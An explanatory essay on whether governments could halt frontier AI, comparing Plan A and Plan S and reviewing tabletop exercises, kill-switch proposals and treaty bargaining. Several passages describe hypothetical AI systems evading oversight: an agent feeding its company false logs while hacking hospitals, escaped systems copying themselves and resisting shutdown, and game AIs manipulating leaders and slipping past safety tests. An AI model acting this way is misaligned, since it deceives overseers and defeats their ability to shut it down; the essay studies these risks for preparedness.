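Better methods make limits on chips less effective, so Plan A aims for most progress to come from adding monitored chips. According to Plan A, compulsory publication would help, because a company that has to share its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. But a government with a secret project could read the same publications. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed punishing researchers for spreading advances in AI. Kokotajlo's side replied that this would have some benefits, but that it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and would also face the usual objections to restricting speech.

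Another commenter tested the research limits by writing a story about them. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, signs emerge that the method may also make AIs more inclined to scheme. The president would have to threaten other leaders over a small change in a technical score while also dealing with a war in the Middle East and an environmental conference.

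The commenter concludes that rules of this kind could slow research by a factor of two at most. The number is a guess, but the story shows a specific way the rules could fail. Each official has something more urgent to do, and each company copies a rival that seems to have got away with a violation. An inspection drill would miss this failure because nobody openly breaks the agreement or hides a chip, so every data centre might pass. To test for it, organisers could give officials a stack of ambiguous reports about research, along with their ordinary work, and see which reports they pursue.

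Inspectors would also depend on many things they could not check independently. Friedman lists the original declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes. Another reader noticed that the plan sets precise targets for counting computation but gives no comparable figures for how much forbidden research could pass unnoticed through permitted work. This complaint seems fair, and useful because it gives engineers something to measure.

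### Plan S

Plan S (for "shutdown"), the scenario's alternative to Plan A, would stop all AI development, perhaps for more than 25 years. The authors call it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". They prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and they think using the time before then is better than returning to the same race later. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* quotes them as saying that the choice may depend on how optimistic someone is about the future of a US-China deal.

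This argument is weaker if governments can make the race slow to restart. A commenter suggested destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make advanced ones, and the machines those factories need. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced models might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. The group replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would matter more if nobody else had advanced AI. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain little on Plan A's large legal projects, but under a shutdown it could slowly pull ahead. The commenter thought spies would probably find the project, and that many of its chips would wear out within about five years.

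The plans would leave the world in very different positions if they failed in, say, 2036:

| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan S with the chip industry dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best legal AI | About as good as top human experts | About as good as when the halt began | About as good as when the halt began |
| Chips available for a new race | Far more than before, unless the rivals destroy the new ones | More and better ones, unless the deal limits them too | Few, with perhaps 10 to 20 years needed to rebuild |
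| Progress on alignment | Several years of work by expert-level AIs | Whatever people achieved with older AIs | Whatever people achieved with older AIs |

Plan A is the better choice for someone who expects the deal to be short and the AIs to do honest, useful alignment research. Plan S looks better to someone who thinks expert-level AIs are already too dangerous or that a halt could last for generations. A written scenario helps by making the disagreement this specific, but it can't supply the missing facts about alignment or future governments.

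### How a halt ends

MIRI's draft treaty is vague about how a halt would end. Plan A describes a successful ending, in which researchers solve alignment and people hand certain powers to AIs they have good reason to trust. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but Plan A also says the deal should finish its work within a decade or two, because chips go missing, technology improves and treaties weaken. A government that expects the deal to collapse soon would have a strong motive to declare alignment solved before it does. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by agreeing on the tests, and on who judges them, before anyone knows which country would gain from passing. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens.

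The scenario is unusually thorough about what happens if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo worries that a race resumed after several years would use ten or even a hundred times as much computation as before, and so go much faster. The plan puts each side's data centres within the other's reach so that they can destroy the chips added since the deal began and return the world to roughly where it started.

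Friedman thinks this could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that feared losing its data centres might seize or destroy the other side's first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this pressure because each side has weapons that would survive an attack, whereas the data centres are meant to be easy to destroy. Also, after years of compulsory publication, dozens of companies might know how to build what only two or three could have built before. Destroying their chips would slow them down, but they would still have that knowledge.

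A halt can also fail while the treaty stays in force. RAND's "Corked Bottle" future combines a pause treaty with covert non-compliance, whereas in Plan A's main story the deal holds and successful cheating appears only in a side branch. The RAND premise may be the harder test of a treaty's exit rules, because a government that is cheating has every reason to stay in a treaty that constrains its rival while it gives up nothing. The rival may suspect the cheating and stay too, because a weakened treaty still seems safer than an open race. A twelve-month notice period for withdrawal, like the one in MIRI's draft, would help neither government, since neither has given notice.

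Regular renewal could bring such a problem into the open. If the treaty lapsed every few years unless both governments confirmed that the inspections had satisfied them, a government with doubts would have to raise them or sign a false statement. But each renewal would also give opponents of the halt a fixed date to campaign for, and its supporters would have to win the argument again each time.

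## Would governments know when to stop AI, and could they do it?

A scenario's writer decides when the characters notice a danger and whether their orders work. In a tabletop exercise, the players have to notice the danger themselves, and they may doubt that anyone could carry out their orders. Since the spring of 2025, organisers in North America and Europe have put more than 200 officials, analysts and technologists through imaginary AI crises. None of these exercises tested a halt to AI development, but the players had to decide whether a situation justified drastic action, and some had to work out how to turn machines off, as governments would have to do in a halt.

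### Deciding that it is a crisis

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed an exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sessions. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a two-turn version of RAND's "Day After" format. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model's developer had public funding and the government's open support.

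Governments deal with cyberattacks all the time, so it is not obvious when a wave of them becomes a national crisis. The players had no agreed threshold, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

It is hard to decide when crime committed with AI becomes a national crisis. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a recent case in which a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. One such theft is a matter for the police, but twenty in a month might be either a national crisis or ordinary crime with better tools.

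An exercise in Washington in April 2025 simulated a crisis closer to one that might prompt a halt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Later reports in the exercise pointed to foreign interference and suggested that China might have achieved AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis, and thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every contingency.

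If he is right, a threshold that describes particular events will miss others. Officials could instead base a threshold on what they don't know. For example, they could agree that an incident becomes a crisis if a developer cannot account for every running copy of a dangerous model within six hours. This rule would apply whether the cause was an accident, a theft or an attack.

Someone also has to be able to tell when events have crossed the threshold. The LessWrong post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends walking through how incidents unfold and setting escalation points according to who can observe what data, and when. A threshold of 100 AI-assisted attacks in a week would be useless if each company saw only its own customers and no agency added up the cases. For harms that are always present, such as deepfakes, the post recommends that governments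 define an acceptable baseline and decide how large a change should trigger escalation. Governments probably need to do the same for AI-assisted crime.

### Relying on the developer

The European players had no reliable way to measure FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they relied on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might have been biased. They also had reasons to hope the assessments were right. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a project it had paid for, and accepting the political and economic damage from opposing a strategic asset.

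This is a serious problem for any trigger based on a model's abilities, because a government may set a precise limit in advance and still depend on the company to say whether its model has crossed it. The players wanted independent technical experts and a formal arrangement for getting information from developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage. In the game, the government could have demanded access to test results before paying, but it had already handed over the money by the time of the crisis.

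Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe led to a public and political revolt. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The industry's planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

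In a real crisis, the companies might therefore offer a prepared plan while officials were still working out what had happened. Some of their advice would be good, since they know their models best. Officials without their own experts would struggle to tell the good advice from the self-interested advice.

### When anyone can run the model

In the second turn of the European exercises, a competitor's open-weight model appeared. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but no comparable way to control a model that anyone could download. Players discussed how to protect critical infrastructure and whether to share intelligence about threats with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

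The timing of a trigger depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on the company's computers, a government can wait for evidence of harm and then order the company to withdraw it. If anyone can download the model, that evidence comes too late to withdraw it, so a useful trigger has to work before release. The government would then have to rely on tests of what the model might do, which will probably produce more false alarms than evidence of actual harm would. A thief could create the same problem by stealing a closed model's parameters. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security protecting model parameters.

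The British government has used a similar argument against having an off switch at all. In September 2026 it rejected a proposed "last-resort power" to shut down dangerous AI, and the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere or others developed them there.

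This is a good argument against relying on a national ban to protect a country from foreign models. It is weaker for the US or China, where companies train many of the most advanced models. It also does not cover a dangerous system running in a British data centre, which domestic legal powers might stop.

### Who did it?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gave players an obviously serious crisis with no clear culprit. It opens with an unexplained cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have taken over cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines such as robots, drones, self-driving cars, and water and power equipment. Similar attacks are happening around the world.

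Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played together in one session. The other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. Findings common to all four runs are more useful than those from one or two, because they came up both in the session with 11 officials and in sessions made up mostly of analysts.

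In every run, the players' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, ideally including China. If they blamed an AI system acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the system could spread. Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

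Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. But waiting for an answer is risky, because players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In a real crisis, a government might spend the first week confronting a country whose help it would need a week later.

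The exercise made attribution easier than it might be in practice. At the start of the second turn, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Real intelligence agencies might disagree for months about who was responsible, particularly if the agents left false evidence. A state and an uncontrolled agent might also both be responsible, since a state could build an AI agent for cyberattacks and then lose control of it.

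Evidence from the first few days about who attacked Los Angeles could decide whether officials even consider a halt, although inspectors would not need to know this to stop a training run in Texas. If the president believed that China had attacked with AI, advisers might see a halt as disarming in the middle of a war, but if they believed that an AI system had escaped, they might see it as an obvious precaution.

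Players identified some "no-regret" actions that made sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Isolating a data centre is the closest of these to a halt. A government could prepare for it without first resolving the larger disagreement about AI, and would gain some practice in stopping one site before it had to stop many.

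### Turning off infected machines

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the cyber-physical systems that might be infected, but questioned whether the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the many companies that make and operate them. Some of those companies would be abroad, because many robots are imported. To decide what to unplug, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which identifies important industries but not the specific machines to turn off.

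The players also worried about the side effects of their own orders and wanted estimates of them before acting. Shutting down a water system to protect it from hackers, for example, would still leave people without water.

Smith and colleagues turned the discussions into a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks:

| | What players wanted | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Targeted shutdown of cyber-physical systems, in coordination with companies | Stopping infected machines without stopping everything |
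| | Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Finding out who owned the agents, and whether the attack was an accident |
| | Flexible options for deterrence | Discouraging other states from exploiting the crisis |
| | Ways to counterattack against the AI | Options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| | Secure communications | Coordinating a response if the AI had compromised ordinary networks |
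| | Backup systems for critical infrastructure | Restoring services such as finance, food and health care |
| | A back channel to China | Building familiarity with the threat beforehand and coordinating a response |
| Playbooks | Public messaging | Preventing panic and guiding what civilians do |
| | Diplomatic channels | Organising international cooperation quickly |
| | Targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure | Avoiding catastrophic effects on residents |
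| | Continuing AI research during a cyberattack | Developing AI-enabled defences |
| | Rules of engagement | Deciding how to fight an autonomous AI system |

Many of these items would be useful in other emergencies, but players disagreed about some details. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

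The most drastic options could do more damage than the attack. At the 2025 Ottawa workshop organised by CIGI and the Canadian government, a group discussing an uncontrollable superintelligence considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, which they acknowledged would cause mass starvation. They also expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions", so a government might not have time to choose even a good option.

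The players' doubts about a shutdown are weaker evidence than an engineering test. They matter, though, because a president is less likely to order a shutdown if advisers say it probably won't work.

### Cutting the electricity

A recent study of American law and infrastructure suggests that the doubts are justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine whether authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Cutting the power is the last of six steps, and each can fail:

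1. The developer or the company using the system monitors it, but the system hides what it is doing.
2. The company disconnects it from the network and cancels its passwords, but the system has others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies are running on other people's computers.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building, unless the operator refuses or nobody can reach them. A court order could help but would take time.
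5. The government makes internet companies cut the connections, but it has to reach many of them, and one missed connection may be enough.
6. The electricity company cuts the power, but backup generators keep the building running.

In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider cutting grid power a weak fallback, and think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies won't act voluntarily.

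Their main example is a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false activity logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version.

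The example shows how triggering a shutdown and carrying it out are connected problems. If the trigger depends on the company's logs, it never goes off. A capable system could also deceive or threaten the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Several safeguards might then fail together, and planners who treat the failures as independent will underestimate the danger.

In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). But Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. A law can direct an official to order a shutdown even if no one has a way to turn off the generators.

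Even a well-designed power switch would not stop a system that can move to new computers faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The second kind calls for resilience, such as reducing the number of systems an AI could attack. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread through the world's networks. That may explain why they emphasized preparations before the crisis so heavily, such as backup systems.

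### Can governments contain a dangerous capability?

Closing one data centre does little if others already have what was inside it. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise deals with this problem in biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, which causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

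Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought restricting AI models was more useful than focusing on the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

The script began with a pandemic, so players had an obvious reason to want surveillance whatever they thought about restricting models. Their preference for it therefore doesn't show that they rejected containment. An exercise set a year earlier, before anyone had designed the virus, would better test whether officials believe that restrictions can work.

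*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an economic model to study attempts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, and it gives other reasons to doubt that containment would last. Controls can weaken over time even if governments do not change them, and measures such as export controls may delay the spread of a capability without permanently containing it. Controls matter most to people who are close to deciding that a capability is worth its cost. If a control adds $1 million to the price, it may deter a small criminal group this year, but if the capability later becomes $1 million cheaper, the group faces the original price again.

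Voluntary restraint by companies has limits too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative held a tabletop exercise on AI and biology for senior international leaders at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. NTI (2025) praises Anthropic for trying to reduce AI-related biological risks but warns that some companies may be less responsible, and that existing institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention are too slow and lack the necessary capabilities.

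These arguments support stopping early as much as not stopping at all. If governments cannot contain a capability after it spreads, a supporter of a halt will want to prevent anyone from developing it. An opponent can reply that a halt is also a form of containment and will weaken for the same reasons. Viral Uplift cannot settle this disagreement because the capability already existed when its crisis began.

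### Shutting down machines and halting development

It would be a mistake to conclude from Robot Insurgency that governments can't halt AI development. The players doubted that they could turn off infected machines all over the country, which is a different task:

| | Shutting down infected machines | Halting frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stop | Robots, vehicles, infrastructure and escaped AI agents | Large training runs and some research |
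| Where it is | Scattered among many owners, possibly worldwide | Mostly in large data centres run by a small number of companies |
| Evidence of danger | People have died and services are failing | There may be only a test result or a disputed warning |
| Immediate harm from stopping | People may lose water, power or transport | Companies lose money and future products |
| How long it lasts | Until engineers have cleaned or replaced the machines | Months to decades |

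The targets of a halt should be easier to find than the copies of an escaped agent. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A government that could not find every copy of an escaped agent might still find the data centres training its successor. Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce than this comparison suggests, because researchers can exchange ideas without a data centre.

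The politics could be harder. After 26 deaths, players did not need to be persuaded that something was wrong, but a real halt might have to begin while AI products were working well and making money. Curi reports that the industry's planners expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly after a catastrophe, but to face a Congress that understands little about the technology and an economy that depends heavily on building AI infrastructure. The planners have an interest in the outcome, though their point about the economy would apply to any government.

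One finding from the exercises points against a halt. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted plans to develop these rapidly. An escaped AI system is one of the emergencies that a halt is meant to address, yet it made some players want more AI. A government that stopped all frontier training would have to reject such requests. If it exempted defensive work, it would have to decide what counted as defensive, even though a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help to repair or exploit them.

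The Ottawa workshop came closest to recommending a halt. Participants proposed that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. But this was a discussion, in which nobody had to order a particular company to stop and nobody played a chief executive who refused.

Organisers could test a halt more directly by changing the second turn of Robot Insurgency. After players learn that AI agents are responsible, the facilitator would hand them a draft order to stop all frontier training in the US for 90 days. Notetakers would record whether the players sign it, what they exempt, and what they want from China first. Running the same exercise without deaths in Los Angeles would help show how much the players' decision depends on visible harm.

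### Preparing before the alarm

The findings support four changes to the design of an off switch, but the exercises have not tested any of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players some of the capabilities they asked for, such as rapid attribution. Comparing those runs with earlier ones would be a first check on whether the capabilities improve decisions.

**Agreed thresholds.** Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that governments agree on "red lines" for particular kinds of crisis in advance and connect them to ready-made tools for responding. A simple calculation shows why different responses need different thresholds. Suppose *p* is the chance that a danger is real, *L* is the loss it would cause, *C* is the cost of acting, and *q* is the chance that acting would prevent the loss. If only average costs matter, acting is worthwhile when

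*p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*).

Suppose a possible danger would cause $100 billion of damage if it were real. If isolating one data centre for a week costs $100 million and would certainly prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when the danger is more than 0.1% likely to be real. If preventing the damage requires a month-long national shutdown that costs $20 billion, the danger must be more than 20% likely to be real. If that shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, this threshold rises to 40%. If its chance of working is below 20%, the shutdown is not worthwhile even if the danger is certain to be real.

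Officials with an unreliable off switch have good reason to wait for more evidence, but the danger may spread while they wait. A more reliable switch would let them act earlier. People would still disagree about when to use it, and that is easier to debate before a crisis than during one. Someone who thinks the loss could include human extinction will set a much lower threshold for a halt than someone who expects a week of disruption at banks.

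**Independent evaluation.** Governments need their own experts, with access to a company's most advanced models before an incident. These experts should also be able to check the company's logs against records that an AI system or a dishonest employee cannot easily alter, such as separate measurements of network traffic and electricity use. In an exercise, organisers could give two groups the developer's reassuring assessment, and give one of them an independent assessment that contradicts it. If both groups make the same decisions, a lack of information is not the only problem.

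People under time pressure may abandon the official procedure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought the first country to achieve AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured responses that would bypass the government's usual processes. A halt procedure therefore has to be fast enough that officials are willing to use it. A rehearsal should involve everyone who must agree to the order, including a judge and the company's lawyers, and should measure the time from the first alert to when the chips stop. Some rehearsals should take place without ordinary phones or email, since an AI system might have compromised both.

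**Physical switches.** Some players in Robot Insurgency thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, because an AI system that controlled the software could ignore a command sent through it. In a data centre, the switch would have to disconnect the backup generators and batteries as well as the grid. Players also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A hacker might also be able to use a switch that officials can operate remotely, and a government could use it against a company or a political opponent. Requiring two people at the site to operate the switch by hand would reduce those risks, but a shutdown would then depend on both being there and willing to obey the order.

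## Would rival states accept a halt and keep to it?

A halt would need the US and China to both want one at the same time and to keep wanting it. In RAND's exercises, all the players advise the same president, so no player can refuse an offer or break a promise. In a few other games, players represent rival governments and companies and choose for themselves whether to race, bargain or cheat.

### Intelligence Rising

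Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing one of these games, Intelligence Rising, in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game usually has 8 to 12 players.

Each turn represents two years. A team decides how to divide its AI research effort and takes up to two "policy actions", which can be anything its members think of, such as recruiting foreign scientists or blockading Taiwan. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides the results, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power. Research advances through four levels. The last is "radically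 transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everybody loses.

Three facilitators drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, so much of the evidence is recollection. They also designed the game, compared notes along the way, and wrote the paper. Most players already knew a good deal about AI, and many were interested in its risks.

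The races in the game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) were partly a product of its rules. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The game therefore gives less support than Axios reports to fears that runaway competition will drive the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. How players responded to the races is better evidence, because the rules left them free to negotiate.

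### Early and late agreements

The American and Chinese teams often started negotiating near the end of a race, when one side was close to developing the most advanced AI. They usually failed to find terms both could accept in time. When they rushed into an agreement, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. At least one party with substantial AI resources usually tried to cheat.

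This result is discouraging for a halt, but the game probably exaggerates the temptation to cheat. The 43 games averaged less than five hours each, and nobody had to live in the resulting world. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep their promises, but players lose that reason in the last turn. Real governments seldom know when their dealings with a rival will end, though they might think they know if the rival seemed months away from an AI that would let it dominate everyone else. The finding therefore applies better to a treaty signed at the end of a race than to one signed years earlier. Teams also rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, so the cheating doesn't show that strong inspections would fail.

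Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over several years and then signing a treaty with rigorous verification. The 2024 preprint of their paper also reports that pausing before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Early agreement may not fully explain the better outcomes, because players who are willing to cooperate in the second turn are probably also easier to deal with in the fifth. Organisers could separate the two explanations by giving some groups a signed treaty at the start and leaving others to negotiate one.

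Starting early also gave governments more time to lose interest. In some games they took strong action on AI safety and then turned to other goals. The American team faced an election every two turns, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to damage trust and existing agreements. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so this result partly reflects what the players thought of Republicans.

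In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deploying it. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of the players knew about the risks and had discussed them throughout the game. This is hard to blame on a treaty's terms. Unlike the officials who showed restraint in the Cold War nuclear games, these teams would have had to give up a victory that was one move away. A halt seems unlikely to work if it relies on the leader to stop voluntarily at the last moment.

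The facilitators also came to believe that a deal has to guarantee the survival of both democratic and authoritarian governments. Without that guarantee, the country in second place may see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and attack first. But the winner could break this promise once it had the AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building the guarantee into the AI systems themselves and letting each side check the other's, which would take unprecedented cooperation on secret technology. Negotiators of a halt would face the same problem when deciding how the halt ends, because a country that restarts with better models and more chips might never need the other's consent again.

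The game can't show whether Beijing would accept a halt. Players in the role of the Chinese government usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the American team did, but most of them were Europeans and Americans, who felt less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

### What each side gets without a deal

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals from a range of possibilities, some hostile to human interests. Other players act as governments, AI companies and the AI safety community. A participant in two of these games has compared them.

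In the first game, which resembled Plan A, an unusually competent American president feared losing control of AI and led an international effort to pause it. The humans paused successfully and won easily. In the second game, the competent and worried leader was China's, who also considered American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players behaved much as people expect their real counterparts to. China sought a pause, the US would not agree, and the AIs won easily.

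Two games are too few to show that the difference in outcome came from which country led the effort, since the AIs' goals and the players' skill may also have differed. The comparison is still useful because the player's explanation, about bargaining power, does not depend on how often either result would recur.

A government will accept a deal only if it expects to do better with it than without it. The US had more computing power and international influence, so without a deal it could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China could expect to lose, so when the US proposed a pause, almost any agreement that gave China a share of the future was an improvement for China. When China proposed a pause, it had little to offer a leading state that didn't fear the race. Even Brazil, an economic partner, didn't support China's proposal because it was afraid to oppose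 the US.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who is worried. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning a race that somebody wins, that the loser gets nothing, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing for anyone. Suppose also that a deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. A country with a chance *p* of winning, which believes that racing carries a risk *r*, will insist on a share of the benefits of at least

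*p* × (1 − *r*) ÷ 0.95.

| | The US thinks racing is 50% likely to end in catastrophe, China thinks 5% | The US thinks 5%, China thinks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share the US accepts | 42% | 80% |
| Smallest share China accepts | 20% | 11% |
| Left to bargain over | 38% | 9% |

In the first case, there is plenty of room for a deal. In the second, a deal is still possible in theory, but it would leave China with at most a fifth of the benefits, and a Chinese leader who refuses to accept American dominance would have to reject it. The table also shows that the more a country fears the race, the worse the terms it should be willing to accept. A government in that position might want to hide its fear, but it also has to make its rival fear the race enough to stop.

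Kokotajlo thinks China could have been bolder in the second game and would like someone to try again, pushing harder for a deal from the start. China had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. By Alexander's estimate, Plan A's monitoring equipment alone would take longer than that to develop, so a game that starts this late can test an emergency deal but not a properly verified one. Organisers who want to know whether China could get a treaty should start the game several years earlier, when China would have time to win over other countries and the US might be less sure of victory.

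The failed negotiation also helped the AIs, which exploited every conflict between humans. They were very persuasive, and beyond a certain level of capability every important leader needed AI advisers. American companies' safety tests missed the AIs' power-seeking because the tests mainly looked for outrageous acts that these AIs would not commit. Real systems may be less persuasive than the player made them. If they are as persuasive, a government negotiating a halt would be taking advice from systems that might prefer no halt.

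### How Americans weigh safety against falling behind

The US position in such a bargain depends on how its officials judge the dangers of racing and of losing. RAND examined this in Two Moonshots, a "Day After" exercise it ran six times. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

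Predd and colleagues report that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. News of a Chinese crash programme could therefore persuade one adviser that a race had become too dangerous and another that the US had to win it.

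Players also had to decide whether to believe what they had heard. China's 12-month schedule might be unrealistic, and the American company had a financial reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. In the bargaining calculation, the loser gets nothing. If coming second is instead only a temporary setback, each side has less to fear from a race and less reason to sabotage its rival, but also less reason to sign an agreement.

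Players often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would make a later halt harder by strengthening the companies that the government might have to stop.

### How long a deal stays worth keeping

A government that gains from signing a halt may stop gaining from it later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines this with a mathematical model instead of human players. In the model, each country would benefit from advancing secretly while the other pauses. A country holds back only if the other is likely to notice in time to restart its own development. Gan calls the time available for this the "response window".

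In Gan's main example, China begins six months behind the US and would take 12 months to catch up if the US alone stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months. Gan's figure is longer because much of China's progress in his example comes from copying the leader, and a country that depends on copying will slow down as the gap closes and there is less to copy. The figure itself isn't independent evidence against the shorter estimate, since Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from an example by the AI Futures Project.

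During a joint pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project could therefore reach the frozen frontier in less time the later it starts. By month 24, a Chinese breakout would take only 5.7 months. Inspectors would need more intensive monitoring to catch it in time, and eventually that monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the deal.

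| Assumption | How long the deal remains worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not worth signing |

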